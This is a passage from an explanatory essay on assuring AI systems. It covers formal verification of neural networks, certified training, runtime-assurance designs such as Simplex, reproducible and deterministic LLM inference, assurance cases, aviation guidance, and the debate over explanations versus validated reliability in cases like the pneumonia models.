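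These verdicts don't come with proofs that can be checked independently, so anyone relying on them has to trust the entire verifier. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Rounding is a problem here too, because many of the algorithms assume exact numbers. Until this year, the competition allowed for rounding in a way that let it accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same query.

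An outsider with only black-box access can't repeat any of this, because the tools need the weights.

### Monotone networks

How hard it is to prove something about a network depends on how the network computes its function as well as on the function itself. ReluSplitter, a program behind one of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more units whose sign is undecided. The two best tools still solved all 120 queries, but PyRAT, which came third overall, solved only 94. Designers can also do the reverse and make networks easier to verify.

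One way is to make every weight zero or positive. Raising an input then can't lower any unit, because ReLU never decreases either, and so it can't lower the output. If each input ranges from a lower limit in the list l to an upper limit in the list u, then every x in that box satisfies

f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u)

The tool finds the exact output range by running the network twice, once with every input at its lowest value and once with every input at its highest, however many units the network has. The interval rule gives exact bounds here because, without negative weights, the lower bound uses only the lower ends of the ranges, and all of these can occur together. If the output should fall as an input rises, the designers reverse that input's sign first. The braking-distance estimator mentioned earlier could use speed as it is and road grip with a minus sign.

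In exchange, the designers get a network that can't represent many functions. A health risk that rises when blood pressure is either too high or too low isn't monotone, so a monotone network will get one side wrong. ReLU networks with non-negative weights can't represent every monotone function either, because they can only bend upwards. The network in the worked example outputs x₂ plus the smaller of x₁ and x₂. This output never falls when an input rises, so the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) give its exact range, [0, 2]. But the function bends downwards, so no ReLU network with non-negative weights can compute it. Adding units that level off, such as the sigmoid, removes much of this restriction and keeps the guarantee. How much accuracy is still lost depends on whether the real relationship is monotone.

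A network trained without the constraint may not be monotonic, so monotonicity has to be checked after training. One new benchmark in the 2026 competition has 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50. The organisers had not yet published a description of the benchmark, and its creators may have picked queries they expected to fail.

Non-negative factors also help in proving properties of models that read text word by word and keep a running memory. Mamba, a recent design, multiplies each memory value by a non-negative number and adds something new. The older GRU and LSTM designs mix memory values using weights of either sign. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measures how large a change to one word's encoding the bounds can tolerate before the proof fails. In a first run on 50 documents, moving the altered word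 from the adjacent position to 128 words away cut this tolerance at least a thousandfold in the typical document for GRU and LSTM. The two models with non-negative factors had no such collapse. A kind of bound that needs more computation did not solve the problem for the older designs. At a distance of 1,024 words, it kept at least a tenth of the original tolerance on none of the GRU documents and 24% of the LSTM ones.

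### Networks with a limited slope

A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the output can change as the input moves:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

For a ReLU network, one valid Lipschitz constant L is the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector. Designers can rescale the weights during training so that no layer can stretch a vector, which gives L = 1.

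For a classifier, this means a single run can prove that the answer stays the same throughout a region around the input. Suppose each class has a score with Lipschitz constant L, and the highest score leads by a margin m. If the input moves a distance r, the highest score falls by at most Lr and any other score rises by at most Lr, so the answer can't change while r is less than m/(2L). The proof requires no splitting, and the rule holds around every input, including ones nobody anticipated.

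The drawback is that a single limit has to cover the steepest direction at the steepest point. In the worked example, each layer stretches distances by at most √2, so L = 2. At the centre of the square y is 1, and the corners are about 0.71 away, which gives y ≥ 1 − 2 × 0.71 = −0.42. This bound is tighter than the one from intervals, but it still doesn't prove the property. A low limit also reduces accuracy wherever two very similar inputs need different answers, because the network's output can't change quickly enough between them.

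Language has many such inputs, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that Lipschitz limits are poorly suited to language models. The limits are based on distance between numerical encodings of words, which is not the same as difference in meaning, and the bound becomes looser with every layer. They also make it harder for attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to select relevant earlier words, to choose sharply, as many tasks require.

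### Training that tightens the bounds

Ordinary training reduces the network's error on each example. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the error over a whole box around each example, so that the finished network has tight bounds where a verifier will later need them. Interval arithmetic usually supplies the bound because it is cheap enough to compute at every step. Since intervals exaggerate, training on them alone produces an overcautious network. One current method, MTL-IBP, therefore minimises a mixture:

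(1 − α) × (error on the worst input that an attack finds) + α × (interval bound on the error)

The first term underestimates the true worst case and the second overestimates it. The designers choose α between 0 and 1. The method makes a proof more likely but guarantees nothing by itself, so a verifier still has to examine the finished network.

Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers this way and submitted them as a benchmark. In the table below, *standard accuracy* is the share of test images the network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved that no permitted change alters the answer. A change of 2/255 means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move by up to 2.

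| Images and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

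Good classifiers with ordinary training exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Part of the difference comes from their larger and more modern designs, but a drop to 57% to guard against a change that people would barely notice rules out most practical uses. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) also cites a drastic loss of standard accuracy as an obstacle to adoption.

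The first two rows also show the difference between being robust and being provably robust. The wide network classifies more images correctly but has a lower certified accuracy. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14.33% of the images for this network, so the share of robust, correct answers could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. For the normal network, it is between 66.04% and 72.62%. Because these ranges overlap, the figures show that the normal network is easier to verify, but not which network is more robust.

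### Training units to keep their sign

In the worked example, h₁ caused no split because its input could never be negative. Such a unit is *stable*. The interval method puts a unit's input between l and u, and the unit is stable when l and u have the same sign, which makes l × u positive. Training can encourage stability with a penalty such as −tanh(1 + l × u), which falls as l × u rises.

Like certified training, reducing the number of undecided ReLU units proves nothing by itself, but it shortens the later search for a proof. Ten fewer undecided units cut the worst-case number of cases to check by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The practical gain is smaller because good tools already skip most of the cases. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, first set many weights to zero, which alone made some intractable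 proofs tractable. Training for stable units then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

A stable unit is either a linear formula or zero throughout the box. If every unit were stable, the network would reduce to one linear formula around each example, which is too simple for many tasks, so designers have to avoid making the penalty too strong. Stability also depends on the size of the box. A unit that keeps its sign under a change of 2/255 may change sign under 8/255.

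### Properties nobody can write down

All these methods require the property to be written as a formula. This is easy for ACAS Xu, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. There is no formula for "is a pedestrian", so researchers usually prove *local robustness* instead, which means that the network gives every image within a small distance of a particular photograph the same label that a person gave that photograph. The proof covers only images close to that photograph. A network can also be robust but wrong, if it gives the same incorrect label to all of those images.

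The boxes often cover only tiny physical changes. MetaRoom, one of the competition's benchmarks, tests whether a robot's classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 queries and found counterexamples to six.

Another approach uses a second network to generate the images. In the cGAN benchmark, this generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the first network estimates the distance from the picture. The property is easy to state, because the estimate should match the chosen distance for every generator setting within a range. The input also shrinks from thousands of pixels to five numbers. Out of 21 queries, the winner proved 8 and found counterexamples to 12. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so someone still has to show that these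 resemble what a real camera records.

### The gap to language models

Dolcetti and colleagues contrast the networks in verification research with language models that have hundreds of billions of parameters. Such models are at least a thousand times larger than VGG-16. The gap is wider among transformers, the type of network language models use, because the competition's vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters. Their creators also simplified them by using two or three layers and an easier form of normalisation.

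The number of possible inputs is a separate difficulty. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens, too many to check one by one. A proof therefore needs to cover a set of inputs with some structure that the verification tool can use, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, considered the effect of small changes to the numerical encoding of each token. They report the first checks of a whole model with 124 million parameters, the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). Their changes reach only 3–7% of the way to the nearest other token, so the range they cover contains no text except the original. They call all their results sound, but the checks of the whole model rely on an error estimate from sampled inputs, which they double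 for safety. They found no counterexamples in 450 combinations of input and size of change, which is good evidence but closer to a careful test than to a proof.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose more meaningful regions, which include the encodings of synonyms. They verified one layer at a time because the tools do not yet scale to the full model. Researchers interpret a layer using a simplified stand-in, and the proofs limit how far the stand-in's output can differ from the layer's. For one layer of GPT-2, retraining the stand-in with verification in mind cut that limit by about 90%. So designing for proof helps here too, though this result covers only a small part of an old model.

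Some properties that developers would like to prove are also false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, the model's prediction of the next word changed in 21% of cases. Not every such change is a mistake, but these changes make it impossible to prove that the prediction stays the same whenever a word is replaced with a synonym.

A more modest option is to prove something about a small network that works alongside the large one. The safeNLP benchmark uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and another identifies medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. Each benchmark query is a claim that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in a box that contains many rewordings of a sentence. The two best tools settled all 1,080 queries, proving 418 and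 finding counterexamples to 662, even though the creators had trained the classifiers to resist such changes. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any real sentence. A proof doesn't cover rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box, and the language model that produces the numbers remains unverified.

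## Arranging the whole system so that it can be checked

When a network is too large to prove much about, engineers can still build the system around it so that the system's most important properties don't depend on the network. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They run the fast program under a time limit and let it rearrange the items in the list, but not change, add or delete any. A short check then tests whether the items are in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead.

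The output is always correct, and would be even if the fast sorter were a person. Without the ban on changing items, a program could pass the check by returning 1, 2, 3 for every list. The slow program ensures that the user always gets an answer, whereas with a certificate alone, the user has none when the checker rejects it.

### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Sorting is an easy case because a program can check the answer before anyone uses it. A flight computer often can't check whether a steering command is right, but it may be able to check whether the aircraft would be recoverable afterwards. The Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s, relies on this second check. The best-known account of it is Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, describes Simplex as a general way to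 combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

A Simplex system has an unverified complex controller, a simple verified fallback, and a decision module that monitors the state and switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two sets of states. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety limit, and recoverable if the fallback can keep the system within those limits from then on. A car heading for a wall at 100 km/h from one metre away is in an admissible state, since it hasn't hit anything, but not a recoverable one, since the fallback can't stop it in time. The module therefore has to switch to the fallback while the state is still recoverable.

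Take a vehicle that is 11 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second. The fallback brakes at 5 m/s², so from speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 10 metres here. The controllers issue a new command every tenth of a second, and one cycle goes like this:

1. The sensors report the distance and the speed.
2. The complex controller proposes a command, say to accelerate at 2 m/s².
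3. The decision module works out the state at the end of the cycle. The vehicle would cover 1.01 metres, leaving 9.99, and its speed would be 10.2 m/s, from which it needs 10.40 metres to stop.
4. Since 9.99 is less than 10.40, the module rejects the command and the fallback brakes.

If the complex controller had proposed braking gently at 1 m/s², the vehicle would have had 10.005 metres left and needed 9.80, so the module would have let the command through. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make the system unrecoverable and accept all others. A simpler design ignores the command and switches at a fixed margin based on the fastest possible change in one cycle. If the vehicle can't accelerate harder than 2 m/s², this design switches when less than 11.41 metres remain at this speed. It is easier to verify than Sha's rule but overrides the complex controller more often.

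The safety argument is an induction. The vehicle starts in a recoverable state, and every cycle, whichever controller is in charge, leaves it in another one. For this to hold, engineers have to prove something about each of the trusted parts:

- **The fallback** must keep the vehicle recoverable from every recoverable state. Here that means the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² whenever the fallback needs them, including on a wet road.
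- **The monitor** must never accept a command that leads out of the recoverable region. Its calculation depends on the sensors and on a model of the vehicle, so it needs a margin for errors in both.
- **The switch** must act in time, and the complex controller must be unable to prevent it. Sha asks for proof that faults in the unverified software can't corrupt the fallback or delay it, which is hard to show on chips whose processor cores share memory.

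Nothing on this list concerns the inside of the complex controller, so its owner can keep it secret or replace it every week without invalidating the proof. An assessor needs to see the other parts, but these are small and unlikely to contain the owner's most valuable secrets.

Sha's real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is new and complicated, while its secondary controller is based on Boeing 747 control laws that had been in use for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller can handle. The complex controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, in which the pilot is the complex controller and the fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

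Later work relaxed parts of the design. In the traditional version, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to a neural network and to retrain it after a mistake. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to verify the fallback in advance. The system instead checks the fallback's plan while running and keeps the last plan that passed, so the plan works much like a certificate. In one case study, simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

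The guarantee covers only the safety limits. If the complex controller is bad, the fallback will keep taking over, and the vehicle will be safe but may never reach its destination. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to do the same job as the learned controller, so a program that can only stop the vehicle may be enough. But this approach works only if somebody can define the safe region. For a system that gives legal advice, refusing to answer would be an obvious fallback, but nobody knows how to write a verified monitor that recognises bad advice.

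### Software independence in voting

An election has no physical state to monitor, and because the ballot is secret, nobody can ask each voter whether the machine recorded the vote correctly. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, proposed that voting systems be software-independent, meaning that an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. The software may contain many errors, as long as there is evidence of the votes that it can't change without detection.

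Voting systems usually use paper to provide a record that voters have checked themselves. Voters can mark a paper ballot that a scanner counts, or a machine can print each vote for the voter to inspect before the paper drops into a box. Officials can then compare a sample of the paper records with the electronic count.

The sample can be small. Suppose the machines report that A beat B by 51% to 49%. If B really won or tied, the machines must have recorded at least 1% of the ballots wrongly, since each vote switched from B to A changes the gap by two votes. Officials draw 300 paper ballots at random and compare each with its electronic record. As with 300 test runs without a failure, the chance that all 300 match is only about 5% if 1% of the records are wrong. That chance is nearly the same whether ten thousand or ten million people voted. A closer election needs a larger sample. If officials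 find mismatches, they draw more ballots and may eventually count all of them by hand.

The calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the paper, that the machines' records were fixed before anyone knew which ballots the officials would draw, and that the audit takes place. NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* lists correcting errors separately from detecting them. The distinction is useful because officials who know that a count is wrong but can't reconstruct the right one may have to repeat the election.

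Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set a stricter standard in 2009. About two million people in five states had voted in the 2005 federal election on machines from the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored the votes only electronically, so a recount would have read the same memory again. They could print the totals, but this showed only that the number of votes matched the number of voters. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009*, the court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without special expertise. It therefore ruled that the use of the machines had been unconstitutional, but let the election result stand.

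The interior ministry had refused to release the test reports and the documents that Nedap submitted for testing, citing company secrets. The Federal Constitutional Court did not decide whether the refusal was lawful, because publication would not have solved the problem. Only specialists can evaluate source code or a test report, and both concern a stage long before the vote. Official approval of the machines couldn't make up for the missing check by voters either. The court accepted that a paper record that voters can inspect would meet its standard, and left open whether other technologies could.

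A paper record therefore makes it much less important whether the software is secret. But the ruling is an obstacle to replacing paper with mathematical proof. Some cryptographic voting systems are software-independent, but few voters could follow the proof that their vote was counted. The ruling also rests on the constitutional principle that elections are public, so it doesn't directly determine a bank's obligations to a customer whose loan its software refused.

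### Runs that can be repeated

Most AI systems leave no equivalent of a paper ballot, so the next best check is often to repeat the run and see whether the same output appears. For this, the operator has to log the whole input, including any hidden instructions and any documents the system looked up. The operator also has to log the exact versions of the model and the software, the settings, and the random seed. The seed is the number from which a program generates its "random" choices, so the same seed produces the same choices.

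A version number helps only if it identifies one particular program. Compilers often insert dates or folder names into their output, so two people who compile the same source code can get different files. In a reproducible build, the developers remove such differences. Anyone with the source code can then compile it and check that the result is identical to the official file, bit for bit, which can reveal a back door added during compilation. If the source code is secret, only an inspector with access to it can make this comparison.

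*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) applies the idea to AI. Training a model is the equivalent of compiling a program, but training a large model costs far more than most outsiders could pay. Developers have their own reasons to make training repeatable. The makers of the Chinese model *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) changed the operations that added numbers in an unpredictable order during training, mainly so that they could trace faults.

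Running a finished model should be easier to repeat, but until recently it mostly wasn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes giving the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. At that setting, a model always picks the most probable next token. The model still produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

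The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can affect the result because of rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1230 + 4 as 1230, and adding another 4 again gives 1230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1230 + 8, which rounds to 1240. Graphics processors keep more digits but have the same problem.

The order of the additions varies with the size of the batch, meaning the group of requests that the server processes together. The software divides up the additions differently for a large batch than for a small one, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because thousands of parallel calculations finish unpredictably, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that the operations a language model uses when answering give identical results if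 they receive identical work.

The fix was to rewrite three kinds of operation so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch. For example, the software previously divided 1,000 stored items into enough equal parts to keep the processor busy, such as four parts of 250. The new version fixes the part size at 256, which gives three parts of 256 and a last part of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

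The researchers measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one, about 60% longer than the standard software.

### Deterministic inference in 2026

Developers adopted the method quickly, though mostly as an option. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode, which users have to switch on and which was still in beta in late 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* used such operations for both training and answering, with what its makers call minimal overhead. Customers of hosted services may get much weaker guarantees. Microsoft warns that its hosted models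 can give different outputs even when the seed and the system configuration identifier are the same.

Speed is the main obstacle. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower operations. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured losses of up to 74%. Its system keeps the fast operations and controls the batch instead. It processes each prompt on its own, then pads every later batch to the same size with dummy entries. This gave 15–324% more throughput than the batch-invariant approach.

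The most recent result suggests that determinism may cause almost no slowdown. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, noticed that the results of many fast operations already don't depend on the batch, and that outputs vary because the software chooses between these operations according to the batch. They fixed those choices in advance. In their tests, the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard modes, while *Detent* took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. They also found that with SGLang's standard settings, changing only the load on the server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

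A "deterministic" mode does not always produce identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores that models give to each possible next token. Three of the four deterministic setups it tested matched every time on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every category on Gemma 3 4B. In vLLM, all 90 comparisons failed when the software cut the prompt into pieces of a different size. vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so its developers hadn't promised matching results for Gemma 3.

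Qin and colleagues responded by building a serving program and proving that it is deterministic. The proof assumes, among other things, that the compiler and the graphics processor work correctly. The program passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it works on only one graphics processor at a time and is slower than the standard modes.

Even a perfect deterministic mode works only under certain conditions. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a rerun gave identical bits when the researchers kept the processor model, software versions, number format and division of work between chips the same. An outside checker therefore needs equipment like the operator's, as well as the weights. Matching outputs can then help confirm which model is running, but they don't show that the output is right, since a program that always returns zero is also perfectly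 deterministic, as Qin and colleagues note.

### Assurance cases

A real system usually needs several kinds of evidence, and somebody has to show that together they support the claim. An assurance case does this with a structured argument that breaks the main claim into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each of them. It separates claims, arguments and evidence, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

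Sha mentions a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. Nobody can verify the patient, but the hospital still needs the pump to be safe. A short assurance case might look like this:

- **Main claim:** however often the patient presses the button, the pump never exceeds the dose limit that the doctor set.
- **Claim 1:** the limiter refuses any dose that would exceed the limit. *Evidence:* a formal proof about the limiter's code.
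- **Claim 2:** the pump's motor can't run without the limiter's permission. *Evidence:* an analysis of the circuit, and tests with the button held down.
- **Claim 3:** the syringe contains morphine of the strength that the nurse entered. *Evidence:* records from the pump's barcode scanner.
- **Argument:** the dose is the volume times the strength. The first two claims limit the volume for a given strength, and the third establishes the strength.

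The first claim has the strongest evidence, but a good reviewer would spend more time on the third. If a pharmacist mislabels a double-strength syringe, the patient gets twice the permitted dose even though the formal proof is still valid.

In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson ask that evidence about a machine-learning system cover all the requirements and operating conditions, be understandable to those who use the evidence, and be relevant to the system's actual use. For a self-driving car, they consider robustness to changes in the weather more meaningful than robustness to changes in image contrast. Many of the proofs about image classifiers described earlier would do poorly on relevance to actual use.

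### What aviation regulators ask for

The clearest case of a regulator asking for this kind of design is in aviation. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more independent systems for later. Applicants have to justify the requirements, the data, the training and the finished model, which EASA calls learning assurance. They also have to record enough data to investigate what the system did in operation.

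EASA accepts that all this may leave too much risk if nobody can explain or verify the model well enough. In that case it asks for a further layer of protection. One suggestion, which is essentially Simplex, is to monitor the model's output and switch to a conventional backup system when necessary. The concept paper is guidance, not law, but in November 2025 EASA published a formal regulatory proposal based on it and invited comments.

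The detailed engineering standard, ARP6983/ED-324, comes from industry. SAE International and EUROCAE formed a working group on AI in 2019 to write it, and regulators commonly accept their joint standards as a way to show compliance. The standard was still a draft at the end of 2025. Its first version is for models that developers train beforehand and then freeze, so a system that keeps learning in flight would fall outside it. Engineers could not assume that such a system still matched the one certifiers had examined.

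## Why evidence of a correct result is asked to come with reasons

Test results show that a system was right on the cases someone tried, but not why it was right. A system that succeeds for a bad reason can fail as soon as that reason no longer leads to correct answers. This is the main argument for wanting an explanation of why the system reached a particular decision, as well as evidence that its decisions were correct.

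Delseny and colleagues mention an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its makers had trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice. Suppose every wolf in the test photographs stands on snow and every husky on grass. The rule "snow means wolf" then scores 100%, and so does a rule based on the animals themselves. We couldn't find out which rule the classifier uses by testing it on ten thousand more photographs from the same collection, because both rules give the same answer on all of them. But anyone who knew that it relied on the snow could predict its mistake on a husky in winter.

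### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The mistake in the next case was accidental. In the 1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

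Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, and his colleagues told the story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Another model, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatic patients in the data did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to send asthmatic patients home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk.

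Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. The asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so the prediction of low risk was correct for them, and the rule would have raised the model's score. The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had thought to look for. They judged the network too risky to use on patients and preferred logistic regression because they could read it.

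In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues tried to avoid this sacrifice of accuracy. They used records of 14,199 patients, with 46 features each, to train a model that adds up one curve for each feature and a few for pairs of features. It learned the asthma pattern again, but a doctor could now see the asthma term and delete it. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read. This approach works well for inputs like age and blood pressure, but a single pixel of an X-ray has no meaning that a doctor could check.

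### X-rays from three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using images from one or two of these sources, then tested them on new images from the same sources and from elsewhere. In three of five comparisons, the networks performed significantly worse on images from elsewhere. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

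One likely reason is that the networks could detect which hospital an image came from. A network trained for this task identified the source of over 99.9% of the images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai. It could use cues such as the metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image to show left or right. The source helps predict the diagnosis a great deal, because about 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only about 1% of the NIH images.

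A model that used no information from the lungs could therefore do well by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. If we pick one image with pneumonia and one without, the chance that the first came from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH is 0.91 × 0.80, or about 0.73, and the model ranks all such pairs correctly. Pairs from the same hospital are ties, which count as half and add about 0.13. The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

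A further experiment suggests that hospital cues probably contributed to the drop in Indiana, though other differences in the images may also have played a part. When the researchers selected training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those two hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score rose at those hospitals but not in Indiana.

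A test at another hospital exposed this weakness, whereas somebody found the asthma problem by reading a rule. So the X-ray case supports better testing at least as much as it supports explanations.

### What different people need reasons for

Explanations have uses besides predicting where a system will fail, and these depend on who receives them. Delseny and colleagues discuss three recipients in the context of certification. *Four Conditions for Building Trusted AI Systems*, an article about AI in the legal system from IEEE, the engineers' professional body, mentions a fourth.

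The certifying authority wants confidence in the system before it enters service. If its staff can see how a model's behaviour relates to the task, they can judge the design as well as the test results. For the X-ray network, they would want to know whether it relied on the lungs or the metal marker.

The operator wants control while the system is running. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis needs to know why the model ranked it above the alternatives before deciding whether to overrule it. A driver who has to take over from a self-driving car has a second or two, so a full account of the car's reasoning, even if accurate, would be a dangerous distraction. Delseny and colleagues think the driver needs to know what the car has failed to handle and what to do next.

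An accident investigator wants to know the cause and extent of a failure. In ordinary software, an engineer who finds the faulty line can usually work out which other inputs would reach it, but a neural network has no such line. If a car fails to see a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat, the investigator needs to find out whether the coat's color, the rain or the pedestrian's pose caused the failure, because a fix for yellow coats may leave the real fault in place.

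A person affected by an AI system's decision wants grounds to contest it. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan because of an unpaid debt that belongs to someone with the same name. If the bank gives the reason, the applicant can correct the mistake. Knowing that the software is right 98% of the time doesn't help her show that her case is in the other 2%. People can also learn from an explanation what would change the outcome. For example, a rejected job applicant might learn that more experience of a particular kind would help.

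Under IEEE's account of transparency, people should have both reliable facts about how developers trained and tested the system and an explanation suited to their knowledge. A defendant may be unable to understand source code that would satisfy an expert. The article also raises concerns about systems that only interested parties have tested. US courts have admitted evidence from software that interprets mixed DNA samples, relying on papers whose results came only from the software's developers or crime laboratories, while refusing to let defence teams inspect the software.

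Better tests could reduce or perhaps remove the authority's need for reasons. They help the loan applicant much less, because an error rate describes a large group of decisions and she is disputing one.

### The argument from reliability

Some critics think regulators ask for explanations too readily. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, a 2019 article by the philosopher Alex John London, applies this criticism to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies mood in bipolar disorder. They use both drugs because careful studies show that the drugs work. On this view, it would be odd to forbid a diagnostic program with an equally good record because nobody can say how it reaches its answers.

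The argument is stronger because good explanations have often misled doctors. Heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors gave them drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The reasoning was clear, and the drugs did suppress them. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo. A randomised trial can reveal such harm without a theory of its cause, because random assignment spreads the unknown differences between patients across both groups.

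Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, extend the argument to AI regulation in general. They want regulators to concentrate on "validation", meaning evidence that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. This is narrower than the sense used so far, which was whether a specification describes what people need. They sort systems by whether they are valid and whether anyone can explain them. They most want to defend "valid-opaque" systems, which meet rigorous standards of accuracy although nobody can follow their reasoning.

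They argue that making a complex model explainable can be expensive and can reduce its accuracy. In the pneumonia project, for example, moving from the neural network to logistic regression would raise the share of pairs ranked wrongly from 14% to 23%. They also argue that explanations can do harm, because people who receive one tend to trust the advice more, even when it is wrong. Regulators who insist on explanations may then get systems that are more persuasive but no more reliable.

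Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel warn that validation must not become an excuse for opacity, and they want developers to provide explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant. They also call for independent testing before and after a system enters service, with human oversight for sensitive uses.

### When the conditions of use differ from the test

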